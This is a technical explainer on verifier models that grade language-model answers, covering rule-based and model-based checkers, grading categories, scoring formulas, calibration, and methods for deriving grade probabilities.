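# Verifier models that grade answers with probabilities: calibration and agreement with ground truth

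## Why a second model grades the answers

A verifier is a model that judges whether another model's response to a question is correct. Developers of large language models use verifiers to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded responses more likely. The verifier usually compares the response with a reference answer. Some verifiers return only a grade. Others assign a probability to each possible grade, which shows how confident the verifier is.

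A reasoning model writes out a long derivation in free text before it answers, so its response is harder to compare with a reference answer than a single number would be. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, QwQ-32B, about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics and the natural sciences. The questions averaged 186 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the responses 4,553. Many responses contained intermediate results and revisions, so a grader had to find the final answer among several candidates before comparing it with the reference. Even a correct final answer could look quite different from the reference. For one physics question, the reference is y = (2/3)x − 20/3 and the response ends with x = (3/2)y + 10, which describes the same line.

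Suppose a question asks which positive x satisfies 4x² = 9, and the reference answer is 3/2. One response ends with 1.5. Another inverts the fraction and ends with 2/3. A third breaks off after "x² = 9/4, so". The first is correct, the second is wrong, and the third is off-task, meaning that it gives no gradable answer. A person would grade all three in seconds, but people cannot keep up with the volume. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models for a single grading project, *CompassVerifier*.

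### Rule-based checkers and model-based verifiers

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows failures at each step in a widely used public ranking of open models. The ranking's old checker searched for the fixed closing phrase "Final answer is", so it extracted nothing from a response that ended "Therefore, the sum of the infinite geometric series is 7/9". It could not convert "100%" or a union of intervals into a symbolic expression. When comparing answers, it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different because it had no rule for rounding.

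Hugging Face replaced the faulty checker with a better one, Math-Verify, and regraded all 3,751 models on the ranking's 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers inside a LaTeX box that the old checker could not read.

Better rules help with the running example, since a checker that evaluates both sides numerically will accept 1.5 for 3/2. They help less when equivalence depends on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigonometry problem that asks for an acute angle. The reference answer is π/4, and a rule-based checker rejected the response 45°. To recognize that the response is correct, a grader has to know that both expressions are angles, one in radians and one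 in degrees. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, given the same pair, converted the units and accepted the answer.

That small model was a model-based verifier, which is a language model that receives the response, the reference, usually the question, and written grading instructions. It may be a general-purpose model or one fine-tuned for the task. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to compare only the final answers, ignore errors in the reasoning, and reply with one letter for correct, incorrect or invalid. They also instruct it to treat different expressions of the same meaning as equal, so nobody has to list the permitted notations in advance.

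Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the task as a composition of two functions:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here q is the question, r the response and a the reference. The function ε extracts the final answer from the response, and ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. In a rule-based checker, both functions are code. A model-based verifier can perform both on the full response, or a program can extract the answer and pass only that to the verifier. The choice matters for the third response in the running example, which gives no final answer. A program that extracts the last expression would pass on 9/4, so the verifier would receive a wrong answer.

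Model-based verifiers can miss errors that a few lines of code would catch. One item in Liu and colleagues' benchmark requires seventeen words in alphabetical order. The response puts "octennial" before "ocean" but is otherwise in order, and human annotators marked it incorrect. The benchmark contains only items on which language-model graders had disagreed, so at least one of them must have misjudged this list.

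*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of grading errors and found that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions. Huang and colleagues use this difference in a hybrid grader that accepts every answer the rules accept and has the model check only the answers the rules reject.

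In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) directly compared Math-Verify with OpenAI's model o3 on 168 cases where the two disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94.05% of them. This is strong evidence for using a model on this kind of material, but the answers were matrices, piecewise functions and similar objects, on which rules are weakest. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it also can't show how often both graders were wrong.

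### With a reference, without one, and by preference

All the graders above had a reference answer, which makes grading much easier because a verifier that cannot solve a problem may still recognise that two expressions are equal. But the grade can be no better than the reference. Liu and colleagues instruct their verifier to always treat the reference as correct. If the stored answer to 4x² = 9 were 2/3, a verifier that followed this instruction would accept the wrong response and reject the right one. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong.

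Without a reference, the verifier has to work out from the question alone whether the response is right. This is easy for the running example, because 4 × 1.5² is 9 and 4 × (2/3)² is not. Most answers can't be checked this quickly, so the verifier must either follow the derivation or solve the problem itself. Its reliability then depends on how hard the question is. One reference-free verifier in the survey by Gupta and Joshi rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

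A preference reward model also scores responses, so it is easy to confuse with a verifier. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, so that it gives the preferred response the higher score. The scores rank responses, but no particular score means that a response is correct. A polite, well-organized derivation that ends in the wrong answer, 2/3, could outscore a correct but bare "1.5". Chen and colleagues consider it unreliable to treat every response above a cut-off score as correct, because judge models built to score qualities such as helpfulness and relevance were not trained to decide whether an answer is correct.

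### From trained verifiers to present graders

The current line of work goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had one model write 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school problems and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution was correct, without showing it a reference answer. Keeping only the top-ranked solution helped about as much as making the first model thirty times larger. The training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Later, reinforcement learning made rule-based checkers the standard. Gupta and Joshi trace the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, both of which took the reward from a programmed check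 instead of a learned preference model. As it became harder to ignore that rule-based checkers rejected some correct answers, researchers returned to using models as verifiers, now giving them the reference answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each released families of fine-tuned verifiers, some small enough to run with little compute. By 2026 Aggarwal and colleagues were using o3 to grade their benchmark and a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to supply rewards in training. Unlike the 2021 verifier, the specialised verifiers of 2025 normally output only a grade, not a probability.

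### Truth, labels and verdicts

Ground truth is whether a response is correct, wrong or off-task. A label is a recorded judgement, made by a person, a program or another model, that stands in for ground truth. A label can differ from ground truth, as when an annotator marks 1.5 as wrong because the reference answer is written as 3/2.

A verdict is the single grade that a verifier gives, normally the one with the highest probability. The verifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to that grade. The following figures are invented to illustrate what a verifier might produce for the three responses to 4x² = 9.

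| Response | Correct | Wrong | Off-task | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends with 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | correct | 0.92 |
| ends with 2/3 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | wrong | 0.96 |
| breaks off | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | off-task | 0.55 |

All three verdicts agree with ground truth. If the verifier had graded 2/3 as correct, that would have been a false accept, and grading 1.5 as wrong or off-task would have been a false reject. Many papers call these errors false positives and false negatives.

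Sensitivity, which papers often report as recall, is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Specificity is the share of incorrect or off-task responses that it rejects. Suppose 60 of 100 responses are correct. A verifier that accepts 54 of those 60 has a sensitivity of 0.90, and if it rejects 38 of the other 40, its specificity is 0.95. It helps to consider the two separately because a verifier that accepted every response would have a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0.

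Neither figure depends on the verifier's confidence, but calibration does. A verifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses are correct. For example, about 90% of the responses to which it gives a 90% chance of being correct should be correct. A single response can't show whether a verifier is calibrated. A verifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated, for instance if 90% of its verdicts are right and it reports 99% confidence in every one.

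### What a probability adds to a verdict

The verdict column of the table does not distinguish a confidence of 0.96 from one of 0.55. With the probabilities, an evaluator can accept the first two verdicts and send the broken-off response to a person. The evaluator can also raise the threshold. If a false accept does more damage than a false reject, it may make sense to accept only responses with at least a 0.95 probability of being correct, in which case even the 1.5 would need a second look.

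Probabilities also change the estimated number of correct responses. Suppose a verifier gives each of 1,000 responses a probability of 0.8 of being correct. Counting its verdicts gives 1,000 correct responses, but if its probabilities are calibrated, the expected number is 800. Calibrated probabilities also help decide whether to recheck a label that a verdict contradicts. There is good reason to recheck it if the verifier is 99% confident, but hardly any if it is 55% confident.

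Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions, which requires only the order of the probabilities. It works just as well if every probability is too high by the same factor. Adding probabilities or setting a threshold of 0.95 requires the values themselves to be right. Ranking can also become less reliable when there are too many candidates. In the same experiments, results for the smaller of the two models improved up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If so, a high probability is weaker evidence when someone has searched for it.

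## The three grades: correct, wrong and off-task

A response is correct if its final answer is right and meets every condition the question sets. It is wrong if its final answer is incorrect or misses any of those conditions. It is off-task if it gives no answer that a grader could judge. A verifier therefore has to decide whether a response contains an answer before it can compare that answer with the reference.

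Most responses clearly belong to one grade. The variants below, based on the earlier question of which positive x satisfies 4x² = 9, are closer to borderline.

| Case | Example | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with this question." | off-task |
| Cut off after the answer | "So the answer is x = 3/2. To check, 4 ×" | correct |
| Endless repetition | "Divide by 4. Divide by 4. Divide by 4." and so on | off-task |
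| Two rival answers | "x is 3/2 or 2/3." | wrong |
| Right answer to a different question | solves 4x² = 25 and ends with x = 5/2 | wrong |
| Unsimplified result | "6/4", where the question asks for lowest terms | wrong |
| Flawed question | the question omits "positive", and the response is −3/2 | no grade until someone repairs the question |

Two published sets of grading rules cover most of these cases, and they sometimes disagree. The third grade is "invalid" in VerifierBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to test their CompassVerifier models. It is "not attempted" in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

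The VerifierBench and SimpleQA rules both put a plain refusal in the third grade, but they differ on a response that reasons at length and then gives up. VerifierBench's annotation rules grade it as incorrect, whereas SimpleQA grades it as not attempted as long as nothing in it contradicts the reference. A response that asserts "No such x exists" has given an answer, and a wrong one, unlike a response that says "I could not work it out."

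One of the prompts that Liu and colleagues wrote instructs the grader to check first whether the last sentence breaks off, and if so to grade the response invalid at once. This would deny credit to the second example in the table, although it states the answer. But a grader can't accept just any matching value that appears before the break, because reasoning models revise their results, and VerifierBench counts a response as incorrect if it reaches the right answer and then abandons it. A truncated response deserves credit only if it has already presented the value as its answer. Likewise, VerifierBench's rule on repetition applies only when the repetition makes the answer impossible to identify, so a response that states x = 3/2 and then repeats that sentence 400 times is still correct.

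A response that lists rival answers is harder to grade. SimpleQA's original instructions count such a list as incorrect even if one of the answers is right. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's revision of the benchmark, counts it as "not attempted" unless the response eventually commits to one answer. Neither rule gives the list credit, so the choice matters only for scores that treat wrong and off-task responses differently. "Wrong" fits the definitions better here, because the response offers values for x and one of them is false.

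A response that misreads the question still offers an answer to it, so x = 5/2 is wrong rather than off-task. If the response had ended with the true statement x² = 9/4, it would have been off-task because it gave no value for x. Similarly, in SimpleQA, the statement that Barack Obama has two children counts as not attempted when the question asks for their names.

Whether an unsimplified formula is acceptable depends on the wording of the question. One VerifierBench item asks for the value of a nested function, and the reference answer is 2√2. The annotators accepted √8 because the instruction in the question is only to "find" the value. Under their rules, √8 would have been incorrect if the question had asked for the simplest form.

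### How VerifierBench got its labels

Liu and colleagues drew their 1,325,293 responses from sixteen benchmarks covering mathematics, science, knowledge and general reasoning. They then filtered out the easy cases in two rounds. In the first, three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters graded each response without written reasoning, and Math-Verify also graded responses from some of the mathematics sets. They discarded the responses on which these verdicts agreed. In the second round, DeepSeek-V3 graded the remaining responses under several prompts, with written reasoning. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into a pool of training data.

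The responses still in dispute were candidates for the test set. A script removed duplicates, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged proofs, open-ended questions and incomplete references. Human annotators then graded about 5,000 responses and wrote down their reasons. Most of these responses were incorrect, so Liu and colleagues removed similar incorrect ones to balance the grades. The final test set has 2,817 responses: 1,092 correct (38.8%), 1,526 incorrect (54.2%) and 199 invalid (7.1%).

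That 7.1% is not an estimate of how often models go off-task in ordinary use, because the responses had been filtered. The voting rounds removed every response the voters found easy, and the script then removed duplicates, which were mostly invalid responses.

### Training and testing CompassVerifier

CompassVerifier consists of three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 96,832 graded responses. Of these, 54,420 came from the training pool. Experts checked 5,000 samples by hand to find where the pool's labels were wrong, and recorded the reason for each failure. DeepSeek-V3 helped turn the recurring failures into 34 templates, which were used to produce another 24,294 examples. The last 18,118 examples train the verifier to recognise equivalent formulas. DeepSeek-V3 made them by rewriting reference answers in up to three other forms, and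 a symbolic algebra program checked that each was equal to the original. Together, the two synthetic sets raised the 7B model's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 87.5%.

The training also varied the wording of the grading prompts and removed parts of long reasoning traces without changing the label. These removals should make the verifier less likely to treat every gap in the reasoning as a sign that the response is invalid.

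The main results use only two grades and count every invalid response as incorrect. Liu and colleagues also report a separate test in which the verifier chooses among all three grades. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three grades. All figures are percentages averaged over the four subject areas.

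| Verifier | Accuracy, two grades | F1, two grades | Accuracy, three grades | Macro-F1, three grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5 | 83.4 | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 69.8 | 74.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 59.1 | 67.7 | 60.0 |

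With two grades, a verifier that calls a truncated response incorrect is still counted as right. With three, GPT-4o's accuracy falls by 8.7 points and GPT-4.1's by 6.7, while CompassVerifier-32B's falls by only 1.4. The general models did worst on invalid responses, and a manual check found that they often overlooked repetition and truncation. Accuracy alone can hide this weakness because invalid responses are rare. A verifier that never used "invalid" but graded everything else perfectly would get 93% of the 2,817 items right, yet its macro-F1 could not exceed about 65%.

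These comparisons somewhat favour CompassVerifier. Its training data came from the same pipeline as the test items, and the filters selected items on which Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 had been inconsistent, which probably lowers those models' scores. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the voting and still scores below all three CompassVerifier models, so selection can't explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may come from a mismatch between the test prompt and the annotators' rules. Under the prompt, a response is invalid if it says that it lacks the information to answer, but the annotators' rules count a response as incorrect if it reasons in detail and then calls the question unanswerable. CompassVerifier could learn that distinction from its training examples, while a general model had only the prompt.

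Liu and colleagues also used several verifiers to supply rewards while training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics. Its average score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 2.7% to 8.9% with the rule-based Math-Verify and to 21.2% with CompassVerifier-7B. It rose to 19.8% with Qwen3-14B, a general model, so most of CompassVerifier-7B's advantage over Math-Verify came from using a model instead of rules.

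### Faults of the response and faults of the question

VerifierBench's "invalid" grade covers responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse. It also covers questions with missing text, and reference answers that are incomplete or don't match the number of sub-questions. Liu and colleagues group these faults because any of them can distort measurements of a model's ability. Their published breakdown gives one count for the whole grade.

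The faults call for different remedies, however. When a response breaks off, the cause is the model or its token limit, and the failure should show up in that model's results. A flawed question affects every model, so the evaluator should repair it or remove it for all of them. A combined count of 70 invalid responses in 1,000 could mean that a model gets stuck in loops or that the benchmark needs editing. In reinforcement learning, a developer would want to withhold the reward from a looping response but remove a flawed question from the training set.

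Combining them also gives the verifier contradictory instructions. The VerifierBench prompt tells the verifier to trust the reference answer, states that the question is valid, and adds "NEVER QUESTION THEM". A verifier that follows this prompt can't mark an item with a flawed question as invalid, even though the annotators' rules require it. Some of the errors on invalid items may therefore come from following the prompt.

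Grades are clearer when "off-task" applies only to responses and faulty questions are flagged separately. One SimpleQA question was about the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, and Wei and colleagues found that the car had been shown in both 2014 and 2015. The response "2015" can still be graded, but no grade for it can record that the question has two right answers.

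### "Not attempted" in SimpleQA and its successors

SimpleQA uses three grades for a different reason. Wei and colleagues wanted to test whether models know what they know, so they regard declining to answer as good behaviour when a model is unsure. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if it hedges, and not attempted if it neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it.

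This definition sometimes makes the grade depend on a few words. If a question asks for the names of Obama's children, the response "Malia" is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted. If a paper has 120,000 citations, the response "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues read 100 responses from each grade and disagreed with their ChatGPT-based grader on only two of the 300. This is good evidence that the grader is reliable on ordinary responses, but weaker evidence for borderline ones. To find borderline responses, Haas and colleagues had the same kind of grader judge each response ten times, with a setting that made its output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. They describe four recurring patterns. Two involve grades that varied between correct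 and incorrect, and the other two involve grades that varied on whether the response was an attempt at all, as when a model replied that it could find no Colombian footballer with the name given in the question.

The scheme is still in use, but prompts define its third grade differently. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts an answer as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), any attempt counts, "even random guesses", and the third grade is only for empty answers and abstentions. Rates of non-attempts from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same prompt.

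*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as 25 where the reference is 24.8. The benchmark's instructions to the model also state that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A gives 600 correct, 300 wrong and 100 off-task responses. Model B gives 600 correct and 400 wrong. With c, w and o for the numbers of correct, wrong and off-task responses, the common scores are:

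| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of all responses | c / (c + w + o) | 60% | 60% |
| Correct out of attempted | c / (c + w) | 66.7% | 60% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c / (2c + 2w + o) | 63.2% | 60% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / (c + w + o) | 30 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate | w / (w + o) | 75% | 100% |

The models tie only on the first score. Whether A should rank higher depends on what its 100 off-task responses are. If A declined questions it would have got wrong, it spared its users 100 false answers, and the net score rewards that. If the responses are derivations that never finished, they gave users nothing, and it makes more sense to count them as failures. If they come from flawed questions, the evaluator should remove those questions from both models' results.

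Dividing correct answers by attempted questions alone gives a model credit for being selective. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. Haas and colleagues report that it was right on 54.1% of those, the second-best result among thirteen models, but on only 19.2% of all questions, which put it ninth. The comparison is uneven because each model is scored on a different set of questions. GPT-5 was right on 53.8% of its attempts, but it attempted 94.6% of the questions, probably including many hard ones that Opus 4 skipped.

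The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two scores, but it encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model with at least a 50% chance of being right always improves its expected F-score by answering. The threshold is often lower. A guess with probability q of being right adds 2q to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it helps whenever q is greater than half the F-score the model would get by abstaining. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

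A fixed penalty avoids this problem. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an off-task response 0 and a wrong answer −p, guessing raises the expected score only when q is greater than p/(1 + p). The threshold is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. Jackson and colleagues chose p = 1, which gives the net score in the table. They acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and place fourth among the 36 models they tested.

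In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is above 50%, because that rate divides the wrong answers by only the 21% of questions that the model did not get fully right. A model can also gain on one score while losing on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower as a result, though within the margin of error.

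The choice matters most when safety filters cause the refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators handled Claude Fable 5, whose filters blocked many biology and cybersecurity questions. Some let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this gave a score of 93.18%, against 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The first figure measures two models combined, and the second counts blocked questions and wrong answers alike. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both kinds of score for the next version. On SRE Bench, where fallback models assisted with 195 of 262 tasks, counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. If evaluators published the counts of correct, wrong and off-task responses, and listed fallback answers separately,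 readers could calculate the score they need.

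## How a verifier produces its probabilities

For each response, a verifier has to produce three probabilities that add up to 1, one for each grade. They can come from the scores a language model gives to label words, from a small classifier attached to a model, from repeated verdicts, or from probabilities the model states in its written output. These methods can give very different probabilities for the same response even when they lead to the same verdict.

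### What the verifier receives

A verifier usually receives the question, the reference answer, and either the full response or only its final answer. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, gives its judges the full chain of reasoning. The reference is a worked solution if the benchmark has one and a bare final answer if not. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives its judge the predicted answer without the reasoning behind it, because that reasoning might bias the verdict.

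*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) shows how large this bias can be. About 36% of the answers in one set from DeepSeek-V3.1 were correct. The judge Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of the answers when it received them alone and 93.6% when it also received the reasoning. False accepts rose from 36.8% to 58.4% of all answers, while false rejects fell from 8.6% to 0.4%. The effect is probably weaker when the verifier has a reference answer.

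Giving the verifier only an extracted answer avoids this bias, but the off-task grade then depends on the extraction program, as with the earlier response that broke off at 9/4.

Without a reference answer, a verifier must base its probability on other evidence. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether another model had answered a question correctly. They gave the predictor the question alone, the question with the chosen answer, or the question with the full response. Each addition improved the predictions, and the wording of the response contributed substantially. Such a probability therefore partly reflects how hard the question looks and how the response is phrased.

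### A softmax over the labels

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-word grade, and the verifier assigns scores of 2.0 to "correct", 0.5 to "wrong" and −1.0 to "off-task". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. "Correct" scores 1.5 higher than "wrong", which makes it about 4.5 times as probable.

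Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured how much information is lost when only the verdict is kept. They had three open models judge their own answers to mathematics problems with YES or NO. They compared the verdicts with the probability of YES by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school problems, AUROC was 0.582 for the verdicts and 0.873 for the probability of YES.

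### Probability outside the labels

The worked example used three scores, but a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and the model might begin its reply with "The" or "Let". Evaluators therefore usually add up the probability of the tokens that express each label, discard the rest, and rescale. With q for the model's original probabilities, Gulati and Wunder compute

p(YES) = q(YES tokens) / (q(YES tokens) + q(NO tokens))

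Rescaling hides how much probability the evaluator discarded. Suppose the three labels together hold 98% of the probability for one response and 5% for another, in the same proportions. Rescaling gives both responses 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, although in the second case the model would almost certainly have written something other than a grade.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked five open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to choose the better of two responses and reply with a single character. Depending on the model, labels and benchmark, the most probable first token was a verdict for between 51% and 100% of pairs. For 924 of the remaining pairs, they forced a choice by comparing the scores of the two verdict tokens, then swapped the responses and repeated the comparison. In 89.7% of these pairs, the forced choice stayed with the same position,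 nearly always the first, so it reflected the order of the responses rather than their content. When the models could write freely before the verdict, the figure was 47.5%.

An accuracy test could easily miss this. The forced reading changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on the difficult pairs either way. In up to 5.5% of the pairs that Villuri and colleagues checked, the judge opened with one letter but concluded with the other after giving its reasoning. A precaution that takes little compute is to record the total probability on the label tokens and let the verifier write freely when that total is low. A similar procedure, which generated text only when the most probable first token was not a verdict, avoided generation in 85.5% of their cases.

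When the label tokens already hold most of the probability, the details of how that probability is read matter much less, at least for ranking answers. Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens, and Gulati and Wunder found that this limit changed AUROC by less than 0.0001. A careless matching rule counted 765 tokens in one vocabulary as NO, including "November", but changing the rule moved AUROC by at most 0.0011. These results are weaker evidence about calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

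### Label names and their order

The choice of labels can change what the probabilities measure. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the labels X and Y with 1 and 2, Qwen3-8B began with a verdict on 68% of pairs, up from 51%.

Many grading prompts ask for a single-letter answer. This format caused a different problem in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking with four possible verdicts. Apart from the letter the model chose, the most probable tokens were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The other three letters each had a probability below one in ten billion. A softmax over the four letters would have given the chosen letter a probability near 1, even though the model's real alternatives were different ways of writing the reply.

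The order in which the prompt lists the labels may also matter. If a model added 0.5 to the score of whichever label comes first, the probability of "correct" in the worked example would be 0.86 with that label first and 0.71 with "wrong" first. The verdict would be the same, but an evaluator with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the response only when "correct" comes first. Averaging over orders cancels a constant preference like this, at least approximately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) does this for pairs of responses by prompting the judge once in each order. For three labels, three prompts are enough to put each label in each position once.

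### A classification head

A verifier can also be an encoder with a classification head, which needs no label words. The encoder reads a whole text and represents it as vectors instead of writing a continuation. The head is a small layer that multiplies such a vector by learned weights to give three scores, one for each grade, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. All the probability falls on the three grades, so none is lost to other tokens. However, the head must be trained on graded examples, and adding a fourth grade means training it again.

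Developers can attach a head to a generative model as well. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, feed the internal states of the model that wrote the answers into one extra transformer layer and a head. The head gives each answer a score z, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the score into a probability that the answer is correct. Scoring 16 candidate answers this way took 0.006 seconds, while a language model that generated text to select the best one took about 130 seconds.

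A classification head is fast, but it cannot work through a problem in writing. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two streaming services cost $10 each before a discount, and a wrong solution uses $10 as the combined price. A verifier with a classification head gave this solution a score of 0.999, while one that first wrote out a step-by-step check gave it 0.0015.

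A verifier's score can come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states of a language-model judge. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) applies linear probes to judges that reason in text. Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the judge's probability of answering YES when a person could review only 5% of answers. The probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors. It ranked answers less well in all six tests where they trained it on one dataset and used it on another, although numerical precision and response length limits also changed in those tests. They warn that the probe's outputs are not calibrated probabilities, because the training gave extra weight to the rarer class.

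### Stated probabilities and repeated verdicts

The simplest method is to ask the verifier for a number, such as "80% likely to be correct". This works even when a provider hides token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of responses. Across groups of similar probability, the average gap between the predicted and actual win rates was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8. In the lowest group they averaged 0.03, but the responses they rated won 31% of the time. Stated probabilities were also sometimes too high. In one group they averaged 0.69, but the responses won only 46% of the time.

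Xiao and colleagues compared similar methods on answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They reported the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy.

| Method | ECE, Llama-3.1-8B answers | ECE, Gemma3-27B answers | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", no special training | 0.219 | 0.197 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
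| Probability stated in words | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.738 |
| "Yes" after training on that model's answers | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| "Yes" after training on eight models' answers | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.890 | 0.865 |

Stated probabilities were somewhat better calibrated than untrained token probabilities, but training improved calibration much more. Token probabilities can therefore be well calibrated if the model is trained on graded answers of the same kind. None of these predictors received a reference answer.

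An evaluator can also run the verifier several times with some randomness and use the fraction of runs that grade the response as correct. If 8 of 10 runs do, the estimated probability p is 0.8. The standard error for K independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/K), which at p = 0.8 is 0.13 for 10 runs and 0.07 for 32. When a verifier gives its verdict immediately, sampling at the model's normal temperature only approximates the softmax probability and uses more computation. Sampling adds information when the verifier reasons first, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning.

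### An average over score tokens

Some graders rate a response on a scale instead of choosing a label. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a scale of 20 levels, where 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. Letters represent the levels, so that the probability of each can be read from the model's output. The score is the average level, weighted by probability:

R = Σ p(v) φ(v)

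Here v is a score token, p(v) is its probability and φ(v) is its numerical value. Kwok and colleagues average R over repeated runs and over separate criteria, then rescale the result to between 0 and 1.

The probability-weighted average score can distinguish responses that have the same most probable score. On a five-point scale, a verifier might give one response probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for scores of 5, 4 and 3, and another response 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most probable score is 5 for both, but their averages are 4.5 and 4.3.

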